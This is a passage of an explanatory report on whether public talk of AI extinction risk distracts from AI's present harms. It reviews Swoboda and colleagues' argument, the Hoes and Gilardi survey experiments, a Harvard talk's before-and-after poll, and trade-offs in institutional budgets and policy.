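The editors of Nature complained in 2023 that talk of doomsday was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study from before ChatGPT's release, had already reported experts' concern that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

Critics usually make this argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote it out in full, as two premises and a conclusion:

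1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

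Someone who fears extinction can also make the opposite argument, that governments have limited time for AI and should spend it on preventing extinction rather than on bias, deepfakes and jobs. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar argument in reply to Nature's editors and other critics who want to push existential risk aside in favour of immediate risks.

The polls suggest that one worry about AI can grow without another shrinking, whereas both versions assume that the total amount of concern is more or less fixed. Between Monmouth's two surveys, worry about human existence rose by 11 points, and worry about jobs and quality of life did not fall. News of AI's present failures over those eight years evidently didn't stop people from becoming more worried about extinction. In YouGov's polls from March to June 2025, concern about extinction, concern about deepfakes and distrust of AI's accuracy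 each rose by five to seven points. People's worries about AI seem to rise and fall together. But each might have risen further without the others, and only an experiment can rule that out.

### Ten thousand readers and one lecture

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and described them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

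Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If the distraction argument is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

They did rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

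One result did favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and at the usual threshold of one in twenty, chance alone would make three or four of that many look significant. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, found a small, non-significant rise instead, so the earlier result was most likely due to chance.

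*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cited the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also noted that Hoes had described existential fears as "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly trying to defend them. That makes the result more credible, but the post overstates it. Everyone in the experiment had to answer questions about bias, misinformation and jobs, and the questions brought those harms to mind. A newspaper reader who has just finished an article about extinction gets no such reminder. The experiment shows that fear of extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms when asked about them, but it doesn't show whether they would think of those harms unprompted, which is closer to what the critics meant by distraction.

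The experiment's categories also differ from those in this report. Job losses and deepfakes count as immediate harms, although both come from systems that work. So the result doesn't show how fear of capable machines affects fear of faulty ones in particular.

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard heard much more about AI risk than five headlines could convey. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, for about 35 more before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

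| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers shifted most, which fits the idea that an argument affects people most the first time they hear it. The drop among experts comes from two people. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer.

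Soares and Kestin ran the survey themselves and had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, or soon forgotten them. The survey didn't cover other harms, so it can't show whether people who became more afraid of extinction began to care less about, say, biased software. It is modest evidence that a sustained argument can persuade people who are already willing to listen.

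### Money, laws and time

A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a government office can work on both. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for institutions, which have limited money and staff, and its first premise applies mostly to them.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the idea that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where nobody was exaggerating the danger of the product. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of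 extinction had captured lawmakers' attention, one would expect the opposite. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That doesn't weaken the examples, but there are only a few, and growing budgets can't show whether anyone diverted money. Suppose a foundation spends £8 million of its £10 million AI budget on present harms. The next year, after a wave of warnings, its budget doubles and it spends half on present harms and half on the dangers in the warnings. If the budget would have doubled anyway, with the same shares as before, present harms would have received £16 million instead of £10 million. If the budget doubled because of the warnings, present harms gained £2 million from them.

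Some trade-offs are clear. The Bletchley summit lasted two days, and ministers could not spend the hours they gave to frontier models on faulty welfare software. Britain's AI institute turned away from bias in 2025, but towards misuse rather than extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that engineers may face the same choice on a smaller scale. A team worried about bias may want to spend its time removing prejudice and abuse from a model's training data, while a team worried about superintelligence may think that this would do nothing to stop a capable machine from pursuing the wrong goal. If the teams share a budget and a deadline, one team's work will have to wait.
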